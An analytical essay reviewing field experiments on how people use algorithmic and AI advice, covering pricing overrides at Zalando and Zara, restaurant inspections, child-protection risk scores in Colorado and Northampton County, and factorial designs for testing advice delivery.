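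Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount. Managers often lower a price because they expect to have too much stock left over. If blocking the discount leaves the company with boots it must sell at a loss in spring, a trial that ends in winter will overstate the benefit of the ban.

A ban can also change decisions that nobody had overridden. In the second experiment, prices rose by about 15% on products with overrides but fell very slightly across the whole assortment. The researchers believe the algorithm lowered other prices to balance the overall price level.

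The results fit the idea that managers had useful knowledge but applied it too broadly. A manager might be right that a boot needs a discount in Germany and wrong to give it the same discount everywhere. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more from country to country. But the experiments did not test whether managers would have done better with a separate discount for each country.

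*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports later experiments in which Zalando compared algorithmic with manual pricing during sales events. The algorithm earned 6% more profit, and the company adopted it. Like the trial in Peru, these experiments did not test what managers could have added by correcting the algorithm.

### Other rules for allowing overrides

An organization could also restrict overrides to the people who are good at them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. To deal with the selective-labels problem, the study used quasi-experimental methods, which require stronger assumptions than a trial that blocks overrides at random.

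It takes many overrides to tell who is good at them. If someone makes 25 overrides, each with an even chance of being right, the standard error of their success rate is 10 percentage points, so a 60% success rate could easily be luck.

A third option is to let the AI's confidence determine who decides each case. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could still see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. When people gave the AI too little weight, it was mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, not because they underestimated the AI.

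### Restaurant inspectors who kept to their own lists

People sometimes override the AI by putting off its recommendations and never getting to them. In early 2016, a large US city tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) found that both predicted health violations much better than the inspectors did, but that inspectors often ignored the recommendations. An earlier draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues gives the details.

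Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The simpler of two algorithms ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and the other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review website Yelp. The city combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list for each inspector and asked the inspectors to work down it. It told them that its data team had added some of the restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

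Restaurants that only the inspectors ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, weighted by severity. Those that only an algorithm ranked highly averaged about 5 more. The two algorithms did about equally well, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

However, inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had put in their top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only an algorithm had. Across both groups, they found about 8.0 weighted violations per visit. We can make two rough estimates by assuming that the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. Inspectors would have found about 8.8 per visit if they had visited the same share of each group, and about 11.3 per visit if they had made the same number of visits but gone to the algorithms' choices first.

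Inspectors may have had good reasons to override the algorithms. Afterwards, they most often explained that the recommendations ignored travel distance, but the draft found that an algorithm had often recommended a restaurant closer than the one they went to next. They also did not clearly favour restaurants with more serious violations or more customers. The restaurants they ranked highly had gone slightly longer without an inspection (181 days, compared with 165 and 153 for the algorithms' choices), but this difference could be due to chance. The published version concludes that inspectors partly had other goals in mind when they overrode the algorithms, but did not achieve those goals substantially better overall.

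Rules of thumb are another possible explanation. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for the simpler algorithm's choices and 1.7 years for the more complex algorithm's. People involved in the pilot reported that inspectors associated older restaurants with violations. Aversion to algorithms, which laboratory experiments have found, is less likely because the inspectors did not know algorithms were involved.

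The pilot is weaker evidence about overrides than the Zalando experiments. The city randomized the order of the list but let inspectors choose which restaurants to visit, and the ones they skipped may have been cleaner. They also had to skip most of the list, since they completed only 361 of 1,042 assigned inspections. To measure how much letting inspectors choose hurt the results, the city could have required a random half of them to follow the list strictly.

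Even then, the number of violations found might not be the right outcome to measure. Violation records partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was, and an algorithm trained on them may keep sending inspectors back to the same places. Few cities seem willing to restrict inspectors' choices. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all left inspectors considerable freedom to decide.

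### When drivers and the platform want different things

The inspectors and the city both wanted to find violations, but drivers and a ride-hailing platform may not share a goal. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied drivers on a large Asian platform that recommended where they should go to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something different.

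Both reactions could be reasonable. A driver who has often waited in vain at a place has some evidence that the algorithm either doesn't include or weighs wrongly, and other drivers' choices can also be informative. But a few bad experiences may be a poor guide to average demand, and drivers who copy each other can all end up in the same crowded spot.

The platform designed the recommendations to make the whole system more efficient, not to maximize each driver's income. Suppose ten drivers are waiting at a station where each can earn $20 an hour, while passengers in a suburb can't find a car. The platform would like three drivers to move, even if they would earn only $16 an hour there. A driver who overrides the recommendation and stays makes the right decision for himself, even though the advice was good for the platform.

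The study helps explain why people override advice, but it does not show whether drivers or passengers would be better off if drivers complied more. A trial to find out would have to measure both drivers' earnings and passengers' waiting times. If drivers lose money by complying, better explanations may not persuade them, and the platform might have to pay them to move.

### Giving the AI the same weight every time

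People can also share the organization's goal, have valuable information, and still use it badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weight in every case. They call this naive advice weighting:

final prediction = *w* × algorithm's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction

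Keeping *w* constant is a problem because the value of the person's information varies. For example, a shop might sell 100 sandwiches in an ordinary week and 160 in the week of a street festival. The algorithm has no data on the festival, so it predicts 100 every week. The manager knows that the festival adds 60 sales but underestimates ordinary demand, so she predicts 80 in an ordinary week and 140 in the festival week. If she gives the algorithm a weight of one half, her final predictions are 90 and 120.

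| | Ordinary week | Festival week | Average error over four ordinary weeks and one festival week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 | |
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Manager alone | 80 | 140 | 20 |
| Equal weight on each | 90 | 120 | 16 |
| Algorithm plus 60 for the festival | 100 | 160 | 0 |

In ordinary weeks she has no information that the algorithm lacks, so she should follow it completely, but she gives its prediction only half the weight. In the festival week she does have important information that it lacks, and half the weight is then too much. Despite her extra information, she does worse overall than the algorithm alone.

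Choosing a different constant weight would not solve this. With four ordinary weeks for every festival week, the best constant weight on the algorithm is 1, which means ignoring the manager. She would do much better to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only for the festival, which would use her private information without bringing in her mistaken view of ordinary demand.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in online experiments in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

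To use private information properly, people have to know which information is private. The sandwich shop's manager might assume the algorithm had already allowed for the festival and leave its prediction alone, or she might add 60 sales that it had already counted. A second experiment therefore tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses without necessarily explaining how it combines them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm *only* on the basis of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

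This may partly explain why loan evaluators chose better cases to override when they saw the algorithm's rationale. It could also explain why overrides vary so much in quality at companies like Zalando, although the pricing experiments did not test it. The online participants worked on an artificial task without customers or targets, so the reductions in error may not carry over to a real business. A retailer could test this by showing a random half of its merchants a list of what the algorithm takes into account, then blocking a random share of overrides in both groups. If feature transparency works, the overrides by merchants who saw the list should add more profit.

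## Trials in which advice led to better results

Some of the best evidence that advice can help the people affected by a decision comes from child protection, where decision-makers often have information that an AI lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Each weekday morning, teams of about five go through the latest reports. They hear what the caller alleged, look up the family's history and discuss the case until they all agree. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases, and many of the other families never learn that someone reported them.

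The AI adviser was a formula that gave each child a risk score from 1 to 20. It predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Removal happens to fewer than 0.5% of children who score 1, 14% of those who score 15 and 48% of those who score 20. Most of the formula's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up. The formula did not use the current allegation.

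Managers encouraged the teams to check the score but left the decision to them, and the training warned against deciding by the score alone. State law requires investigating a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. It does not allow an investigation if the caller doesn't describe abuse or neglect, however high the score.

The trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children. The trial randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to the teams or hidden from them. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again, which matters because the average child was the subject of about two reports. When scores were available, teams recorded them at least 73% of the time, and they may have looked at others without recording them.

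The researchers measured results by linking the children to statewide hospital records, which include visits whether or not anyone investigated the family. They combined five kinds of visit into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, deliberate injuries, diagnoses of maltreatment, and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. They counted visits starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to treatment for a neglected condition.

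| Change when teams could see the score | All 4,681 children | 3,431 children first reported in the trial's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | −0.050 (*p* = 0.046) | −0.062 (*p* = 0.032) |
| Hospital visits for injuries | −21% (*p* = 0.068) | −29% (*p* < 0.05) |
| Share of children in the worst 1% on the harm index | −60% (*p* = 0.004) | About −two-thirds (*p* < 0.01) |

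Teams investigated about the same share of reports with and without the scores, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families.

### Better decisions without following the score

The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores, but they did seem to choose better. Among children first reported in the trial's first year whom the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was later 0.074 standard deviations lower if the teams had seen the score. The children in both arms were similar at the start, and the teams investigated similar shares of them, so this suggests that teams with the score left fewer endangered children without a visit. The difference is significant only at the 10% level.

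Investigators also found injuries more often when the team had seen the score, on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had not. They did not normally see the score themselves, so they were probably visiting different children rather than looking harder.

Better decisions need not follow the score. The allegation and the law often determine whether to investigate, regardless of the score. The score also measures how much danger a child is in, not how much another investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another may add little. A child with a lower score might benefit much more if their mother has just moved in with a violent partner.

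Grimon and Mills propose that the score summarized a long and disorganized family history, so the teams could focus more on the current allegation and on what had changed. Their evidence comes from notes the teams wrote as they talked. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 59%. The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points, from 65%.

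These changes are small, and the researchers found them only after two other methods of text analysis had revealed no patterns and they had chosen groups of words that fitted their theory. They had not planned the analysis in advance, because they did not know they would get the notes. The changes may also be partly due to the tool's display, which showed a separate score for each child and so gave teams a reason to write about siblings.

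The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, as one would expect if the score reduced mental effort. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes expressed uncertainty, such as with a question mark or the word "unclear", and hardly changed when they did not. The benefits were also concentrated in cases with long discussions and among children with recent hospital visits. But these children also had more harm to prevent, so the pattern would be similar if the score had helped in some other way. Discussions lasted about 20 minutes with or without the score, so if the score freed any attention, the teams used that attention on the same case.

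A simple model in the paper shows how a score can help people who do not follow it. Workers estimate a child's risk by combining the average risk, α, with their own impression of the case, *m*:

estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γ*m*

The weight γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the workers' impression. If the two variances are equal, γ is 0.5. If a clearer view of the family's history then halves the noise variance, γ rises to 0.67. The workers rely more on what they know about this child and less on what they assume about children in general, and the variance of their errors falls by a third.

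In the trial, teams that did not see the score investigated Black children with below-median scores 43 percentage points more often than other children with below-median scores. Among teams that saw the score, the gap was about 2 points. The model could also explain this result. Suppose workers assume an average risk of 6 for Black children, and their impression of one child is 2. With γ at 0.5 they estimate a risk of 4, and with γ at 0.67 they estimate 3.3.

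This result is fragile. The trial included only 170 Black children, and race was missing from the county's records for 29% of all children. The reduction in the gap is not statistically significant when the researchers add race data from hospital records, or when they use the analysis they had registered in advance, which treats the score as a scale from 1 to 20 instead of dividing it at the median.

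### How solid the Colorado result is

An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injuries as its main result, and the current one reports 21%. The larger figure excludes children first reported in the last five months of the trial. Excluding them is reasonable because the researchers could follow some of them for only about three months, and because teams could see scores for everyone, including the control group, after the trial. But the researchers had not planned this exclusion, so the full sample is the safer basis for a conclusion. In the full sample, the fall in injuries just misses the usual threshold for significance and the fall in the harm index just meets it, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen the index's five kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

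The average also depends heavily on a few children. The worst 1% is about 47 children, and a 60% reduction implies that roughly 31 were in the control group and 15 in the slightly larger group with the score. These children had between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations more harm than average. If the typical figure was about 6, preventing such cases would account for the whole average effect. An index that records whether a child had each kind of visit, but not how many, fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

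Preventing severe harm to even a few children would still be valuable. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children ended up in the worst 1% and that each case of maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500, for a total saving of at least $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so it would pay for itself even if only a quarter of those savings were real.

The estimated effect is large enough to call for some caution. Moving an investigation from one child to another reduces harm only if investigations protect children. In the first-year sample, teams investigated 31% of children after the first report. If those investigations produced the entire average gain of 0.06 standard deviations, each one prevented about 0.2 standard deviations more harm than an investigation chosen without the score. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during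 the trial had a harm index 0.46 higher than the others. Each investigation needed to prevent less harm if investigations after later reports also helped, but the true benefit may well be smaller than the estimate.

It is unlikely that families in the group with scores avoided hospitals for fear that a doctor would report them, because the county investigated families equally often in both groups. The researchers also checked less urgent visits, which should not depend much on maltreatment, and found no significant change. This check is weak because its confidence interval runs from a 28% fall to a 36% rise.

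The randomization also had problems. A software error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. The attempted correction made large groups of siblings without a recorded mother more likely to be in the group with scores, which the analysis adjusts for. The two groups had almost the same harm index in the six months before the first report, although children in the group with scores were somewhat less likely to have visited a hospital at all.

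The same teams handled both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from families with scores to the rest, which would hide part of the benefit. Teams could also have put less effort into families without scores, which would exaggerate the benefit. Grimon and Mills found no sign that a family's results depended on how many other families had scores that day. This eases the concern about effort, but their test, like the one for spillovers in Dane County, can't detect habits that built up over months.

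### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no arm in which the AI decided alone, because the law does not allow that. Grimon and Mills instead used a bounding method, similar to the one in the Dane County analysis, to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

The researchers favour the AI by assuming that every child whom the workers investigated, but the AI would not have, would have been just as safe without the investigation. Even so, the AI alone did slightly worse than workers with the score, unless an investigation reduces a child's harm index by more than about one standard deviation, which is implausible. The difference is not statistically significant. The AI alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no apparent reduction in harm to them.

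The county would probably have gained little by making the teams follow the score more closely. Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth. But when teams that had the score chose not to investigate such children, the children fared only slightly worse than the average child in the control group.

This is reasonable evidence that the county should not have replaced its workers with this formula. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the formula had no access to the allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case. A language model that could read the caller's report would compare much better with the workers. Grimon and Mills argue that leaving the allegation out was useful because workers knew exactly what they could add. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, since every team that received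 a score received the same kind.

### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also found that a risk score improved outcomes in child protection. The trial covered 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors received the usual case records, with or without an algorithmic risk score.

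Using the score, the county gave services to more of the children at the highest predicted risk and placed more of them in foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Afterwards, there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the score | Teams of social workers | Supervisors |
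| What they decided | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No increase in investigations | More foster care and services |
| Main improvement | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

In both counties, people made the final decisions, and children appear to have done better when those people could see a score. Supervisors in Northampton County did more for the children the score ranked as most at risk, but the Colorado teams did not. This may be because the two groups were making different kinds of decisions. A history of serious problems is a good reason to watch a case closely, but it doesn't give a county legal grounds to investigate a trivial complaint.

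The Colorado teams achieved better results with the same number of investigations, so if the effect is real, the score must have improved their choices. In Northampton County, placements and services rose for one group and hardly changed for the rest, so the county probably intervened more overall, and some of the benefit could have come from that rather than from better choices. Adding a third group of supervisors, who could order the same amount of extra help but had no score, would separate these two explanations.

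Later reports are also a less independent outcome than hospital visits. Foster care separates a child from the household that people were reporting, so new reports may become less likely whether or not the placement helped the child. Services can have the opposite effect because they bring families into contact with more professionals who must report what they see. Because foster care is a drastic intervention, a fall in reports is not enough to show that the additional children placed there were better off.

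The Colorado trial provides little support for the effect on reports. The share of children reported again fell from 61% by 1.8 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and the share removed from home did not change detectably. A third trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, tested a similar tool in another agency. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but disruption from COVID-19 left it too small to measure effects on the children.

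### Suggested replies for customer-service agents

Commercial trials can measure results within minutes. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2025) at a meal delivery platform, where some customer-service agents received AI-generated suggestions while they chatted with customers. These agents responded faster and engaged customers more deeply, and their customers' mood improved more during the conversation.

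The least experienced agents gained most. The arithmetic of the 1,000 cases would lead us to expect this if new agents make more mistakes that the AI can correct and have less knowledge of their own to set aside when they follow it. Among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, the assistant seemed to help strong performers and harm weak ones. One possible reason is that agents could send a suggested reply as written, whereas entrepreneurs had to work out which general advice suited their business.

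The AI's suggestions were very useful when customers wanted to cancel something, but less useful when they wanted to escalate a complaint, which seems to have been beyond the AI's ability. The AI therefore helped most with routine requests, unlike the score in Colorado, which helped most in complicated cases.

The advice backfired with customers who had talked to a chatbot before reaching an agent. They became unhappy when the agent used AI, because the quick replies made them suspect that they were still talking to a machine. An organization that measured only speed would have counted these conversations as successes. Testing the AI on its own would not have revealed the problem either, because the quality of the suggestions was not the cause.

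Customers' mood in a chat is a reasonable outcome for a service department to measure, but it is only an indirect measure of what the company ultimately wants. An agent can please a customer with an unnecessary refund, and a customer who leaves the chat satisfied may still order elsewhere next time.

### Can the successes show what makes advice work?

In all three trials, people received the advice as they were making the decision and were free to reject it. At least in Colorado, the workers also had information that the AI did not, namely the allegation. These features may be conditions for success, but the fact that the trials share them does not establish that.

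Advice may need to arrive at the moment of decision and go to people who can reject it and who know things that the AI does not, but these conditions are not enough to improve results. They also held for the judge in Dane County and the clinicians in Kenya, yet the judge's decisions did not become detectably more accurate and the clinicians' patients did not measurably benefit.

Successful trials can share a feature that had no effect on their results, which is easy to miss when looking only at successes. Suppose 80% of all trials let people reject the advice, and this has no influence on the result. The chance that three successful trials all have the feature is 0.8³, or 51%. Someone who examined ten such common but irrelevant features would expect to find about five of them in all three successes.

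The differences between Colorado and Dane County suggest other explanations. The social workers decided in groups, where one person can question another's reading of the score, while the judge decided alone. The score in Colorado also condensed records that workers would otherwise have had to search under time pressure. The two results may also differ less than they seem to, because the benefit in Colorado was only just statistically significant and the Dane County analysis could have missed a small benefit. The trials differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

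A better test varies the conditions at random within one organization. In another experiment from the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) did this with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company, varying the work procedures, training, incentives and decision-making authority that came with an AI tool. Sales performance improved when these suited the way a salesperson thinks, but otherwise salespeople could do worse than without the AI, apparently because they were unsure of their role or stopped using the tool.

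## Choosing how the advice is given

In a trial of an AI adviser, the treatment effect is the combined effect of the advice, the screen it appears on, the users' training, their incentives to use or ignore the advice, and the rules for rejecting it. If a city puts an accurate risk score on a page that caseworkers rarely open, a trial will probably show no benefit.

A null result may therefore rule out only one version of the package. For example, the Kenyan trial found no measurable benefit to patients, but they might have benefited if the clinics had promoted AI Consult as much as during the earlier rollout.

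### One sales tool with opposite results

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026) classified the salespeople in the pharmaceutical experiment by cognitive style, meaning how they prefer to think and organize their work. Adaptors like to improve established methods, while innovators like to replace them. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, one group worked as usual, a second received a standard version of the tool, and a third received the tool with procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives suited to each person's style.

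| Compared with salespeople working as usual | Meetings booked | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | −20% | −20% |
| Version fitted to cognitive style | +40% | +16% |

Salespeople with the fitted version sold about 45% more than those with the standard version (116 compared with 80, if the control group's sales are 100). If the company had tested only the standard version, it would have concluded that AI reduces sales by a fifth. The school's announcement gives no margins of error, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

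Krakowski and colleagues have only qualitative evidence that confusion about roles caused the losses. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* adds that fitting the package to the person increased use of the AI, and that this partly explains the gains. That explanation is less certain than the effect on sales, because nobody randomized how much people used the AI. Salespeople with more meetings, for example, may have had more reason to log in.

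The experiment can't show which of the four elements mattered, because the researchers fitted all four at once. The company might have achieved most of the gain with training alone. Some of the gain may not have depended on AI, since no group received fitted procedures, training and incentives without the tool.

A further test could show whether fit matters by giving some adaptors the package designed for innovators and some innovators the one designed for adaptors. If both groups sold more with the same package, that package would simply be better, and the company would not need to classify its staff.

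### Separating the parts with a factorial design

A factorial design randomizes two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs. Suppose the city wants to know when to show caseworkers the AI's advice and whether to let them practise first on closed applications with known outcomes. Caseworkers who have neither the adviser nor practice are right in 80% of cases. The table shows invented results for caseworkers who have the adviser.

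| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears when the file opens | 80% | 83% |
| Advice appears after the caseworker records a first answer | 81% | 88% |

The cheapest package, in the top left, is no better than having no adviser. A city that tested only this package would give up on an AI that could raise accuracy by 8 points.

Practice adds 3 points when the advice appears immediately and 7 when it appears later. The main effect of practice is the average of these, 5 points. Showing the advice later adds 1 point without practice and 5 with it, so its main effect is 3 points. The interaction, 7 − 3 = 4 points, is how much more practice helps when the advice appears later.

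A factorial design is efficient because everyone contributes to the estimates of both main effects. With 100 caseworkers in each of the four groups, the city can compare the 200 who practised with the 200 who did not, then regroup the same 400 by when they saw the advice. Two separate trials of the same precision would need 800 people in total. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people, as does estimating a difference in effect between two equal subgroups.

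The number of combinations also doubles with each element that can be switched on or off independently, so the four elements of the pharmaceutical package would produce 2⁴ = 16 versions. A company could test a carefully chosen half of them, but it could not then distinguish some of the effects from each other.

Comparing these four groups shows which version of the adviser is best, but not whether any version is better than no adviser. To test that, the city needs a group without the adviser. It also needs a group that practises but never gets the adviser, because practice on closed cases with known outcomes could improve people's own judgement.

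*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows the drawback of changing several things at once. The experiment involved 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. In one arm, pairs of employees followed a set procedure for using the AI together, and each person had training that presented it as a "thought partner". In the other arm, pairs used Copilot however they liked and had ordinary technical training. If employees' beliefs about AI changed more in one arm over the day, the procedure, the training or both could be the reason.

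*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) avoids this problem with a factorial design. An AI advised 240 people on how to rank three pharmaceutical stocks. The researchers independently varied whether the AI matched its manner of speaking to the person's personality and whether it matched its arguments to their background and values, with 60 people in each combination. Because the researchers chose stocks that were comparably good investments and the AI argued for one ranking, the experiment can show which kind of personalization is more persuasive, but not which leads to better decisions.

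### AI feedback with and without the AI label

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used a factorial design to separate the quality of an AI's advice from people's reaction to being told it came from an AI. The experiment took place at a large Asian financial company, where call-centre employees phone borrowers with overdue payments. Employees received a daily email pointing out mistakes in their calls from the day before and suggesting better wording.

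The experiment randomly assigned 265 employees to receive feedback from either an AI or an experienced manager for a month. It independently randomized which of the two the email named as the source, so about half the employees were told the wrong source. The managers did not know which source the emails would name. The table shows average daily collections in local currency (1,000 is about $143), with the number of employees in brackets.

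| | Employees told that a manager wrote it | Employees told that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers wrote the feedback | 10,489 (66) | 9,994 (66) |
| The AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 (69) | 11,212 (64) |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more on average than those who received managers' feedback. Employees who were told their feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who were told it came from a manager, regardless of who had written it.

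An ordinary trial would have compared only the two groups that were told the truth. Collections were 6.9% higher with openly labelled AI feedback than with openly labelled managers' feedback. This is the most relevant comparison for a company that will tell its staff the truth, but it understates the effect of the feedback itself, which was about twice as large. The company could try to recover some of the difference by changing how it introduces the AI.

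The group that knew it had AI feedback had also collected slightly less than the others in the month before. Measured as improvement over that month, switching to AI feedback and disclosing it raised collections by about 9%. By the same measure, the AI label reduced collections by 506 a day when the AI wrote the feedback and by 530 when managers did. These reductions are almost equal, so there is little sign that the label's effect depends on who wrote the feedback.

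The AI identified about 24 mistakes per email on average, compared with 11 for the managers, and suggested more corrections for each. Tong and colleagues treat this as higher quality, although a longer list of mistakes is not necessarily better. The stronger evidence is that employees who received the AI's emails collected more money.

The label also changed how far people followed identical advice. By the fourth week, employees who thought a manager had written their AI feedback had stopped making about 18 of the mistakes flagged in the first week, compared with about 14 for those who knew the AI had written it. In a survey afterwards, employees told that the AI had written their feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs. A follow-up trial could add a third factor, such as a promise that the company will not use the system to replace staff.

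The results are remarkably regular. The source of the feedback, the previous month's collections and a few other characteristics explain 96% of the variation between employees, even though each employee called a random list of borrowers. It would be hard to predict which borrowers pay, so luck should probably account for more of the variation, and a replication would be valuable.

The paper's advice on who should get AI feedback goes beyond its evidence. Tong and colleagues suggest AI feedback for veterans and managers' feedback for novices, because telling employees that their feedback came from an AI did less harm to those with longer tenure. But everyone in the experiment was on probation and had been at the company for seven months or less. These novices collected more with the AI's feedback even when they knew it came from an AI.

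Disclosure can also make people less willing to deal with an AI. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes an experiment by Xu and colleagues with more than 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers engaged less with a logistics company's voice chatbot when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. The drop in engagement was smaller when the chatbot used interjections and filler words, as people do. Sounding more natural may keep drivers engaged, but it doesn't make the chatbot's information more accurate.

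### A banker with the final say

The German savings bank in the experiment mentioned earlier was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In the first stage, Yang and colleagues had 27 bankers assess loans, first alone and then with an AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say over the advice. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

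In the second stage, customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then saw advice and could change their minds. About one in seven later received the real proceeds of one decision. The analysis covers 130 customers in three randomly assigned groups:

- 45 received the AI's advice.
- 42 received the advice of a banker working with the AI.
- 43 received that same advice, described as coming from a banker, with no mention of AI.

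The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans. Customers were still 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences in the advice itself. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone.

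Customers followed the advice about as often when they thought the banker had worked alone as when they thought the banker had worked with an AI, which suggests they did not expect the combination to give better advice. But the descriptions of the advisers differed in other ways, and customers saw an accuracy rate for the AI but none for the banker alone. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 100 people in which the advice and the stated accuracy were the same with and without the banker. They conclude that the banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust.

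The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones. This difference fits the idea that people want a human's reassurance when they are uncertain, but by a rough calculation it could be due to chance.

Customers also did better financially with the banker involved. The paper reports a 45% higher final payoff, but that figure comes from a model of the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives great weight to avoiding payoffs near zero. It does not mean that customers earned 45% more euros. Suppose 8 customers in 100 lose their whole €100 and the other 92 keep theirs. If better decisions prevent those 8 losses, the average payoff rises from €92 to €100, or about 9%, but the model's estimate would be about 45%.

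The gain depended on the advice being good enough to follow. If a reassuring human made the caseworker in the 1,000 cases accept 15.5 percentage points more of both the good and the bad corrections, accuracy would rise by 0.155 × (15 − 10), or about 0.8 percentage points. With a weaker AI that offered 100 good corrections and 150 bad ones, the same increase in acceptance would reduce accuracy by about 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI.

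Incentives can also raise reliance on an algorithm without clearly improving decisions. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimated Airbnb prices with or without an algorithm's help. Paying them for performance made them work harder and rely more on the algorithm. Describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise also increased reliance, especially among people on fixed pay. According to the summary, the incentives did not reduce performance, but they may not have improved it either.

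### Price recommendations at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how changes to a screen affected managers' adherence, meaning how often they followed an algorithm's recommendations. The fashion retailer Zara used the algorithm to recommend price cuts during clearance sales. A 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers earned more when revenue was higher, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly.

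In Zara's winter 2010 sales, managers responsible for countries where the company owned the stores followed 61.0% of the algorithm's price recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the algorithm had recommended leaving unchanged.

Before the algorithm was introduced, managers usually cut a price if the stock would not otherwise sell out by the end of the sales. The algorithm instead recommended prices meant to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. But its screen, modelled on the old weekly reports, still prominently showed how long the stock would last. Managers departed from the recommendations more often when the stock was selling slowly, which suggests they were still using the old rule.

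Zara then added to the screen the revenue figure that the algorithm was designed to maximize, which had no significant effect on adherence. Later it added a reference point to help managers interpret that figure. With both changes, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from the original 46.4%.

Zara did not randomize either change. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimated the effects with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, but not those that affect only one. Franchise managers might have come to trust the algorithm anyway as they gained experience with it. And because the second change was added to the first, its estimated effect may have come from the reference point or just from managers having had more time with the revenue figure.

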